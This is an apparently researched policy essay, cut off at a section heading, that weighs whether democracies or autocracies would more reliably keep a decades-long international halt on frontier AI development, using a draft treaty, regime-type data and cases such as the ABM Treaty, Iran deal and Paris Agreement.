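# Democracies and autocracies as keepers of a decades-long halt on frontier AI

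## What a decades-long halt would ask of governments

A halt on frontier AI is an international agreement by states to stop the development of artificial intelligence beyond a set level of capability or computing power. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build in data centres full of specialised chips. People who propose a halt mainly fear that someone will create superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it.

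No government has agreed to a halt. One that did would be promising not to do something it could do and might gain from. It might have to keep that promise for decades, longer than most leaders stay in office and many systems of government survive. The value of a halt therefore depends partly on what kinds of states sign it, and there are two rival views about whether democracies or autocracies would be worse at keeping it.

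### The draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out, article by article, what governments would promise under a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, and they offer their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

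The main limit applies to training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. Engineers measure its scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and more operations generally yield a more capable model. Under the draft, states would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains an existing model. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any other run above 10²² FLOP. Smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so signatories would give up a scale of training their companies had already exceeded. People could keep using existing models, and the draft leaves room for exemptions such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

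A limit on computing power would not be enough to sustain the halt, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold each year, which would reduce it by a factor of roughly 59,000 over ten years. States would therefore also ban research that improves frontier methods and track the people able to do it. They would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored buildings. Governments in office twenty years later would still be paying inspectors, policing scientists and refusing industry requests.

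The United States and China would run the halt through a two-member Executive Council, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but left everyone else free to continue, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all other states through influence and shared benefits, and through sanctions where those fail.

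The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect a halt of "potentially decades", and Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier research agenda from the same institute, wrote of "years, decades, or centuries". Their reason is that nobody knows how hard it will be to give a very capable AI goals that are safe for humans. A five-year pause might cut the risk a good deal and still be too short. States might lift the limits once researchers had a years-long record of solving such problems, experts agreed that the methods work, and controls on misuse were in place. Each new government would have to judge for itself whether the world had met these conditions. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how a halt could survive short-term changes in domestic politics. They say only that it must be stronger than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the United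 States left three years after signing.

A state could leave the agreement if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties, and gave 12 months' notice (the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days). During that year it would remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment while inspectors watched. Other states could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence, normally starting with sanctions and using sabotage or air strikes only as a last resort.

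Under the draft, a state that withdrew would still be obliged to hand over its data centres. But the handover would depend on that state's cooperation, and it is hard to see who would compel the United States or China, both nuclear powers, to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also mention stronger measures that they leave out of the draft, including kill switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips.

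### Thirty years of governments

If a halt lasted thirty years, the United States would hold seven or eight presidential elections during it. Because nobody can be elected president more than twice, at least four presidents would normally have to maintain the halt.

Autocrats face no such timetable, but they age and they have rivals. A ruler who signed at 60 would have to stay in power until 90 to see out the thirty years, and few come close. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, studied autocracies between 1946 and 2010 and found that leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted. The regimes, meaning the basic rules about who may lead and who shapes policy, lasted about twice as long on average. Their durability varied widely, with about 13 per cent of military regimes collapsing in a given year, compared with about 2 per cent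 of monarchies.

A thirty-year halt will almost certainly outlast the time in office of the leaders who sign it, in democracies and autocracies alike. Democracies change leaders and ruling parties on a public schedule, while autocracies do so irregularly. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies also brought down the regime.

### Kinds of regime and how scholars code them

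A country's regime type depends on how its leaders gain power and who can remove them. In a democracy, voters choose the government in free and fair elections and can vote it out. In a party-based autocracy, the ruling party's elite shares power with the leader and can constrain or replace them. In a military autocracy, senior officers play that role. In a personalist autocracy, one ruler controls appointments, policy and the security services, and no group can reliably check or remove that ruler.

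Political scientists need rules for classifying countries as democracies or autocracies. The Polity project scores each country from −10 to 10 and suggests treating those at 6 and above as democracies, those at −6 and below as autocracies, and those in between as "anocracies". Not all researchers follow this suggestion. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) cites a count of at least 18 ways researchers have used Polity scores to identify democracies.

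Lührmann and colleagues instead use data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of attributes. To count as a democracy, a country must hold elections that score above 2 on each of two scales from 0 to 4, one for real competition between parties and one for fairness. It must also score above 0.5 out of 1 on an index of electoral democracy, which covers free expression and free association, among other things. Liberal democracies meet these standards and have courts and legislatures that restrain the executive. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that fall short of the standards for democracy, and closed autocracies hold no meaningful elections for the chief executive.

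*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It classes China as a closed autocracy and Russia as an electoral one. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy for the first time in over fifty years, though it is close enough to the border that measurement error could put it on either side. Legislative constraints on the president fell furthest, which matters here because defenders of democracies as treaty partners mainly point to constraints on leaders.

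Geddes and colleagues classify 280 autocratic regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus: a party, the military as an institution, a royal family, or a narrow group around one person. Some regimes are hybrids. A general who rules without restraint from other officers counts as personalist, which coders judge from facts such as whether he has had fellow officers killed or jailed. Neither Polity's scale nor V-Dem's four types separates party rule from one-man rule. Polity gives military and personalist regimes similar scores, usually a little higher than those of party-based regimes, so testing treaty-keeping with Polity scores alone reveals little about whether one-man rule makes regimes less likely to keep treaties.

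This coding also has weaknesses. Lührmann and colleagues object that it leaves coders to judge what makes an election "reasonably fair". A broad label can also miss a party-based regime's slide towards one-man rule. According to Frantz's page on the *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, the same three scholars added traits that vary over time and a measure of personalism for a later book, *How Dictatorships Work*.

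### How a commitment ends, and what a lapse costs

Withdrawal means openly leaving an agreement by the procedure it provides. In 2019, the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had no end date, citing Russian violations. Non-renewal needs no such step, because an agreement with a fixed term expires unless the parties extend it.

The draft halt cannot expire in that way, but parts of it can. The head of its technical body may tighten the computing limits immediately when a delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If methods kept improving despite the research ban, Washington or Beijing could let the halt weaken without breaking its terms by withholding consent to tighter limits.

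A government commits an open violation when it publicly breaks the terms but stays in the agreement, for example by announcing a forbidden training run and turning inspectors away. In a concealed violation, it breaks them secretly and claims to comply. Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers help detect concealed violations, but they don't stop a government that is willing to cheat openly. For that case, Scher and colleagues rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

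Most treaties can still be useful when some states leave or never join. A state that abandons an emissions agreement for four years and then returns has added four years of emissions. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT and North Korea built them after leaving, but the treaty still generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has no such room for failure, because a breakout to superintelligence must not happen "even once".

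In the worst case that proponents of a halt describe, a lapse produces a system that kills everyone, leaving no government to rejoin the halt. Even a lapse that produced something milder would do lasting damage. A trained model is a file that people can copy, so a government that returned could delete its own copy without knowing whether others existed. Its engineers would still remember how they built it. If the model were dangerous merely to run, limits on training would no longer be enough, and states would also need more invasive controls on use. Other countries might do the same after watching one party race ahead.

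A government also would not know in advance how far it could safely go. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, likened continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. In the same talk, Scher compared the market for CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals that states banned under the Montreal Protocol, with the stock-market value of Nvidia alone. The first was about $10 billion and the second $4 trillion. These figures measure different things, but the temptation to resume AI development is clearly much greater. However, Scher also said that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. Leaders who believe this have a strong reason to keep their promise to halt.

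How dangerous a short lapse is depends on breakout time, the time a determined state needs to build a dangerous model once it starts trying. The draft leaves chips in existence, so breakout might be quick. Scher and colleagues suggest that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which is longer than two presidential terms.

### The two positions

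People who think democracies would be worse at keeping a halt worry chiefly about withdrawal. Every four years American voters can elect a president with no commitment to the halt, and an opposition party has good reason to attack it. Voters can easily see delayed medicines, lost growth and a surrendered technological lead, but they seldom reward politicians for preventing a catastrophe. AI companies and their investors can fund candidates, lobby legislators and argue in public that the danger has passed. The halt would have to survive seven or eight presidential elections, and losing one could be enough to end it, since a single term may be long enough to train the kind of model it was meant to prevent. Foreign governments know this too, and will start hedging against the next president as soon as the current one signs. On this view, a ruling party that expects to govern for generations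 is better placed because it can overrule its own companies, maintain an unpopular policy for decades and pick successors who share the commitment.

People who think personalist autocracies would be the weaker keepers reply that a promise is only as reliable as the constraints on whoever made it. A democratic leader who wants to drop a halt has to get past legislators, courts, civil servants, journalists and voters, and the other parties can follow the argument. A personalist ruler can change course overnight and tell nobody. A ruler who can close a laboratory by decree can also open a secret one, and an engineer who thinks of reporting it risks prison or worse. Such a ruler may also have more reason to gamble. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death after their ouster, against 37 per cent in party-based regimes, so a technology that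 seemed likely to keep them in power could justify almost any risk in their eyes. When the ruler dies, the successor may not feel bound by the promise. A democracy would probably leave the halt in public, giving other states months to respond, but they may not learn that a personalist ruler has broken it until the model already exists.

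## How a new government can end its predecessor's commitment

A new government may have obvious reasons to drop its predecessor's commitments, but it is less clear how often new governments do so. People who expect elections to wreck a halt assume that they usually do. It is also unclear whether elected governments do this more than others, though the best evidence goes against the common view that they do.

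### The successor's calculation

Suppose a president signs a halt. AI companies and their investors object, the opposition attacks, and the president may have to win legislators' votes with concessions on other matters. In return, the president gets some safety and a good deal of credit from supporters who fear superintelligence. The agreement becomes part of what the president hopes to be remembered for, and the president would look foolish or dishonest dropping it after vouching for it in public.

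A new government inherits the burdens of the halt, but the credit for it stays with the predecessor. If the new government won with votes and money from people who opposed the halt, leaving would please them, and staying would mean bearing those burdens for a rival's achievement. It weighs what it would gain by leaving against what it would lose, and may decide differently from the government that signed, even if nothing about AI has changed.

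Some evidence suggests that personal attachment to a promise matters. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Leadership Changes and Military Coalitions*, studied joint military operations from 1946 to 2001. They argued that a new leader is less bound by a predecessor's decision to send troops, and found that changes of leader were associated with early withdrawal. For example, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, who had campaigned against the Iraq war, ordered home the Spanish troops sent by José María Aznar's government within days of taking office in 2004. But Spain was not typical of the Iraq coalition. According to *Paths towards coalition defection*, a study of the democracies that took part, a change of leader led to early withdrawal only when the new government was on the left and no election was near. Many governments withdrew under the same leader who had sent the troops.

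Leaving a halt has consequences abroad and at home. Abroad, Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, used records of all treaties registered with the United Nations to show that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. This damage spreads further into unrelated subjects when the exit has larger material consequences. Those of leaving a halt would be very large, so Schmidt's findings suggest that the damage should reach many subjects. It would also be slow to appear, perhaps coming after the new government had left office, while that government's supporters would be pleased at once. This matters because concern for reputation may be the main reason the parties stay in. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement whose members cannot switch off each other's chips, and concludes that the great powers would comply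 mainly to protect their reputations.

A government that ends its predecessor's commitment may lose little support at home. Before the 2024 election, Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to an imagined foreign crisis. Half read that the president was Kamala Harris and half that it was Donald Trump. People tended to approve of the response when the president was from their own party and to disapprove of the same response when the president was from the other party. Voters who judge this way will not punish their own president for leaving the other party's agreement. Leaving may also weaken public support for the agreement itself. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* describes research in the United States and Argentina in which signals of withdrawal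 reduced support for the Paris climate agreement, especially among the withdrawing leader's own supporters.

A successor can also threaten to leave to win better terms, and then stay. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, only three or four a year worldwide. They estimate that governments carry out about one threat in ten, and they see most exits as a last attempt to renegotiate. In 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the exit before the waiting period ran out. A new president could likewise threaten to leave a halt to get, for example, a higher computing limit. But this would be much more dangerous, because other parties might start preparing to race before they knew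 whether the threat was a bluff.

### New leaders and new supporters

Not every new leader is in the position of the successor described above. Political scientists call the groups whose support keeps a leader in power the leader's supporting coalition. When Gerald Ford replaced Richard Nixon in 1974, the voters, donors and interest groups behind the presidency stayed much the same. Iran's 1979 revolution replaced both the shah and his supporting coalition, and within weeks the new rulers left the Central Treaty Organization, the shah's alliance with Britain, Turkey and Pakistan. A change of coalition should matter more than a change of leader, since supporters largely determine how much a leader would benefit from leaving a commitment.

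*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines whether a state is more likely to abandon a military alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader comes to power with support from different domestic interests than the last one. It uses original data on these changes in support and covers alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. The changes were associated with early abandonment in non-democracies but had no effect on its probability in democracies.

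Democracies change coalitions far more often than autocracies, but in these data the changes did alliances no detectable harm. Autocracies seem to break more promises when their coalitions change. This counts against the view that elections make democracies bad partners. The finding covers non-democracies as a group, so it doesn't show how party-based and personalist regimes compare. Unlike a personalist regime that falls with its ruler, a ruling party that keeps choosing successors from its own ranks could go decades without the kind of change that endangers alliances.

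Democratic institutions seem to keep policy steady even where no legal commitment is at stake, so signed treaties may not fully explain why the democracies in the alliance data were steady. No treaty obliges a government to vote as its predecessor did in the UN General Assembly, and a new leader can change course with one instruction to an ambassador. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) found that a new supporting coalition led to changes in a country's votes there, especially in non-democracies.

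*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the comparison to economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were steadier than autocracies on alliances, UN votes and sanctions. On trade, they were no steadier, and a new coalition made policy change more likely in both kinds of state.

The trade result may be the most relevant one for a halt. In peacetime an alliance costs most firms and voters little, whereas trade policy takes money from particular industries, which know what they are losing and organise to get it back. A halt would take money from one of the richest industries in the world every year for decades. But sanctions also cost exporters money, and democracies were consistent on those, so trade is an imperfect analogy.

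There is also a selection effect in the alliance findings. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, looked at alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that democracies allied with each other were more likely to promise to consult in a crisis than to commit themselves in advance to fight. They argue that democratic leaders foresee how much a broken promise would cost them and so make promises they expect to keep. Some of the steadiness may therefore come from modest promises, and a halt is not a modest promise. (Gartzke and Gleditsch, in other work on alliances, argue that democracies may be the less reliable allies.)

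Most of this evidence also comes from a less polarised America. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, an article on the 2022 study, Leeds said that Brexit and the changes Trump made in his first term "may be exceptions" to a century-long pattern. Myrick is more pessimistic, arguing that democracies are steady because voters, legislatures and opposition parties hold leaders to account, and that polarisation weakens all of these checks. Polarisation may already be harming the United States' reputation abroad. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,000 British adults, in which those prompted to think about American polarisation viewed their country's relationship with the United States less favourably.

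### Three American exits

In each of the following cases, the United States left an agreement after the presidency passed from one party to the other.

The **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** is the closest of the three to a halt, because two rivals promised not to build something both could have built. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that a country without them has less reason to start a nuclear war. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice under the same "extraordinary events" clause as the draft halt.

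George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, eleven months after taking office, that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended the following June. He said that other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, some of them with missiles to deliver them, and that the treaty kept the United States from developing a defence. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that had never entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed a new agreement to cut their deployed warheads, so leaving had few immediate consequences for Bush. A more serious consequence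 may have come in 2018, nine years after he left office, when Putin unveiled nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and presented them as Russia's answer to the American exit.

**The Iran nuclear deal.** In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and close inspection, in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Barack Obama's administration treated the deal as a set of political commitments. The UN Security Council endorsed it, but nobody signed it, the Senate did not vote on it as a treaty, and it had no withdrawal clause or notice period. According to Myrick, many people in the White House at first expected moderate Republicans to back an agreement. Instead, Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter during the talks telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse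 it.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, and he restored American sanctions in stages over the next six months. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, and the agency's head confirmed this the day after Trump's announcement. Britain, France and Germany expressed regret, stayed in the deal and tried to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left the country rather than risk American penalties. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them step by step.

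Inspections can reassure a government that wants an agreement to work, but they did not keep President Trump in the Iran nuclear deal, because he thought its terms were bad even if Iran honoured them. A halt on frontier AI could fail in the same way if a new president thinks the limits are a mistake, even with every data centre accounted for.

**The Paris Agreement.** Obama brought the United States into the 2015 climate agreement by executive action, again without a Senate vote. Members could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, and then had to wait another year to leave. Trump announced the exit in June 2017 and gave formal notice on the first permitted day, in November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was a member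 again thirty days later. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This one took only a year because the three-year bar had lapsed.

Both times Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, he gave mainly economic reasons, saying that it unfairly burdened American workers and taxpayers. In 2017 France, Germany and Italy replied that the agreement could not be renegotiated. No other country left while the United States was first out.

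### How many changes each agreement survived

A change of ruling party is not enough to end an agreement, since the ABM Treaty survived one in the 1970s. The table counts how many changes of president each agreement survived before the one that ended American membership. It adds two treaties that the United States has also moved to leave: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement.

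| Agreement | How the United States joined | Changes of president survived | Of these, changes of party | President who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Senate approval, 1972 | 5 | 3 | George W. Bush |
| INF Treaty | Senate approval, 1988 | 4 | 3 | Trump |
| UN climate convention | Senate approval, 1992 | 5 | 5 | Trump (announced 2026) |
| Iran nuclear deal | Executive action, 2015 | 0 | 0 | Trump |
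| Paris Agreement, first time | Executive action, 2016 | 0 | 0 | Trump |
| Paris Agreement, second time | Executive action, 2021 | 0 | 0 | Trump |

The treaties that the Senate approved survived at least three changes of party, while the commitments that presidents made alone ended under the first president from the other party. This doesn't show that a Senate vote alone would protect a halt, since presidents often act alone because they can't get one. The same opposition that kept the Iran deal out of the Senate later elected the president who left it. A halt that won the required two-thirds of senators would start with support in both parties, and that may protect it more than its legal form would. Myrick argues that polarisation is pushing presidents towards commitments that need no support from the other party and are easier to leave.

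Republican presidents signed all three of the Senate-approved treaties, and later Republican presidents moved to leave them. Party labels are a poor guide to coalitions over thirty years. The voters and interest groups behind Bush in 2001 differed from those behind Nixon in 1972, and by the 1990s missile defence had become a Republican cause. A halt could therefore lose the support of the party that signed it, even if that party stayed in power.

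The history of the ABM Treaty also suggests that a change of government ends a commitment only when circumstances favour it. Ronald Reagan wanted a shield against missiles at least as much as Bush did, and in 1985 the Reagan administration announced a looser reading of the treaty that would have allowed more testing. Congress resisted, Reagan stayed in the treaty, and Bill Clinton's administration went back to the stricter reading. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan, and Congress had made national missile defence official policy in a law that Clinton signed. If Al Gore had won in 2000, he would have faced the same pressure and might have kept seeking amendments with Russia. Still, Bush decided to withdraw so quickly that the election probably mattered.

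On the Soviet and later Russian side, the treaty survived five changes of leader and the collapse of the Soviet state. The first three changes left the Communist Party in power. The fourth replaced the whole regime, and Boris Yeltsin's Russia kept the treaty anyway, contrary to what one would expect from the alliance data. But the Soviet government had violated the treaty while remaining in it, by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, as it admitted in 1989.

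The exits in the table show that a change of president can be enough to end an agreement when the new president's supporters oppose it and leaving has no serious consequences. American AI policy has already swung with the presidency, so a new president's supporters could easily oppose a halt. These cases can't show how often turnover ends agreements, because the table includes only agreements that the United States left or announced it would leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived more changes of president than any of them.

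### Slower exits and returns

Negotiators can decide how long it takes a later government to leave an agreement. The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took so long that voters elected a new president the day before it took effect. The twelve months' notice in the draft halt would give much less protection, since a president who gave notice on the first day in office would be free to build frontier AI for the last three years of the term.

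Finke would make the notice period shorter still, at four months, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke's concern is that an outside country could acquire enough chips to draw level with the members, who would need to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke also warns that a signatory with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to break the terms. A long notice period might therefore slow a hostile successor but also turn some withdrawals into violations. A fixed term with a vote on renewal has a different weakness, because companies would know years ahead when to lobby and could prepare to resume development on the day the limits expired.

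A change of government can also bring a country into an agreement. Australia's John Howard refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and Kevin Rudd signed the ratification papers on his first day as prime minister in 2007. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that about half of the states that leave an international organisation later return, often after politics at home has changed. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump and returned under Biden. A third exit is due to take effect at the end of 2026.

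A halt is vulnerable between signature and ratification. Böhmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, argues that a treaty is less likely to be ratified when the leader who supported it is replaced by one with a different base of support. A president who signed a halt late in a second term would run that risk.

Some agreements are also much easier to rejoin than others. Biden could rejoin Paris with a letter because the other members had carried on without the United States. He also wanted to restore the Iran deal, but by the spring of 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. That summer Iran elected a more hardline president, and the talks failed. A halt between the United States and China would be more like the Iran deal, because neither country would have much reason to keep to its limits while the other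 was building frontier AI. A president who wanted to return to the halt after four years would probably find that China had also spent most of that time building.

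## What binds elected governments to earlier promises

Voters often replace the government that made a promise, but in the alliance data of Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, democracies were no more likely to abandon an alliance after a change in the leader's supporting coalition. Political scientists have several explanations for this, some of which depend on conditions that a halt would not meet.

### The price of going back on one's word

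An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) used the idea to explain how states learn whether a rival is bluffing. In its model, two leaders in a public confrontation repeatedly choose whether to attack, escalate or back down, and backing down does more damage at home the longer the confrontation lasts. A leader who escalates anyway is probably serious. Democratic leaders should be especially believable, because voters can remove them fairly easily. Other scholars have since extended the argument from threats to promises.

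Audience costs are hard to observe because a leader who expects to be punished heavily for an empty threat won't make one. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments inside opinion surveys. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others, the president threatened to intervene but didn't. The United States stayed out in every version, so a difference in approval had to come from the empty threat. Tomz also varied the invader's regime, motives and power, the American interests at stake, and how far the president escalated before backing down. The empty threat reduced support for the president by about 16 percentage points, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation.

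A halt is a promise to hold back, nearly the reverse of a threat. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both kinds of commitment. They gave 2,226 Americans a version of Tomz's scenario that added a president who promised to stay out of the war and then sent troops. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed.

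| What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% | – |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% | – |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

The penalty for breaking the promise to abstain was 12 points, compared with 22 for the empty threat, and new information removed nearly all of the smaller penalty. This is discouraging for a halt because AI research constantly produces new information. A president who wanted to leave could point to a promising safety method or an intelligence report about a foreign laboratory, with some experts in support. Chiba and colleagues cite evidence that democratic publics want their leaders to honour legal commitments, so a treaty may bind a president more than the statement in the experiment did. But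 if the treaty had an exit clause, a president could leave legally by giving notice.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of such costs. Leaders avoided threats that would commit them to act, preferring to warn of unspecified consequences. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that leaned against war punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

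The point about vagueness applies only partly to a halt. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is much harder to reinterpret than a warning of "grave consequences", so signing would bind a president more tightly than leaders in crises are usually bound, though leaders who dislike being bound may refuse to sign. The point about voters seems to me more serious for a halt, because if most voters came to think the limits were a mistake, few would punish a president for dropping them.

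The theory also has a gap when leadership changes, because the presidents in these experiments break their own promises. A successor who campaigned against a halt and then left it would be keeping a promise to voters, and might face an audience cost for staying in.

### Consent to enter and consent to leave

Democracies usually divide power among several actors who can each block a decision, such as a second legislative chamber, a coalition partner or a court. The more of these actors there are and the more their views differ, the fewer changes they will all accept. A promise that needs their consent is therefore slow to make, and also slow to undo if leaving it needs their consent too.

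Requiring parliament's approval to leave an agreement can keep a country in it, but only if parliament is willing to withhold that approval. In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The main opposition party sued, the High Court ruled in February 2017 that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked its notice the next month. In Britain, the Supreme Court likewise ruled in January 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could start the process of leaving the European Union, but Parliament passed one within two months.

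The American constitution requires two-thirds of senators to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty. A later president may therefore be able to take the United States out of a halt without the Senate's consent, even if the country needed that consent to join.

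*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) found that treaties approved by the Senate outlast congressional-executive agreements, which need only ordinary majorities in both houses. Senators get no vote on withdrawal, so the difference probably comes from how the agreements are made. Presidents may reserve Senate approval, which is harder to get, for commitments they expect to last.

Congress can try to restrict a president's power to leave a treaty. In 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though it is unclear whether a court would enforce that law against a president who refused to comply. Domestic criminal law may protect a halt better. To carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress made it a federal crime for private citizens to possess chemical weapons. If it also made it a crime to train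 AI systems above the halt's limit, the ban would still apply to American companies after a president left the halt, until both houses voted to repeal it.

However, enforcing a law is up to the executive. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times. If a president likewise declined to enforce a halt on frontier AI, a company might still hesitate to spend billions on a training run, because a later administration could prosecute it. But TikTok's American partners took a comparable risk.

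Vetoes can also hurt a halt. Its limits would have to fall as methods improved, and if Congress had written a number into law, lowering it would take another act, which could be blocked. Congress could let an agency set the number, but a president hostile to the halt would then appoint its head.

### Tying a successor's hands

A government that fears what its opponents will do in office can write a promise that is hard for them to break. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, used alliances from 1945 to 2003 to test whether democratic governments do this. A defence pact leaves later leaders less discretion than a consultation pact because it commits them to close military cooperation with an ally. Mattes found that a government was more likely to choose a defence pact when its potential successors had different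 views of the alliance, when it expected to lose power soon, and when the drawbacks of binding itself were not too great.

West Germany shows how such a commitment can outlast the government that made it. The Social Democrats opposed joining NATO when Konrad Adenauer's government did so in 1955, but they accepted membership in 1960 and kept the country in the alliance after entering government in 1966. By then NATO's war plans included West German divisions and the country depended on allied troops for its defence, so leaving would have been far more disruptive than never joining.

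The nearest equivalent for AI would be a physical measure, such as destroying chips or dismantling a factory. A new president can withdraw from a treaty with a letter but cannot restore the chips or quickly rebuild the factory, so this would bind successors much better than any wording. But it would be extremely expensive for the government that did it, and in Mattes's results governments are less inclined to bind anyone when doing so is expensive.

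Chiba and colleagues, however, found that alliances with a larger share of democracies among their founding members more often required only consultation in a crisis, or limited promises of defence to particular circumstances. Of the 536 alliances they studied, 32 per cent required only consultation. Of the 260 that promised defence, 45 per cent limited the promise. The United States, for instance, restricted its duties under the 1954 Southeast Asia treaty to "communist aggression" so that it would not have to defend Pakistan against India. The data cover only the terms that every member accepted, not what each government wanted.

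The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A leader who doesn't know what the country's interests will be in ten years wants flexibility, while one who is confident about those interests but distrusts the opposition wants to leave it as little flexibility as possible. A president negotiating a halt would have both worries, and would also need legislators' votes. Many legislators hope to hold higher office later, and Chiba and colleagues suggest that this makes them press for looser terms.

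Caution of this kind could leave a halt with few real restrictions. Negotiators might ask for a higher computing limit, broad exemptions, or a duty to consult before a large training run in place of a ban. Consultation is useful between allies who expect to agree, but under a halt a government could consult its rivals and begin training the next day. But if democracies promise only what they expect to deliver, partners could learn a good deal about a democracy's intentions from its decision to sign a strict halt.

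### Punishing the leader and forgiving the country

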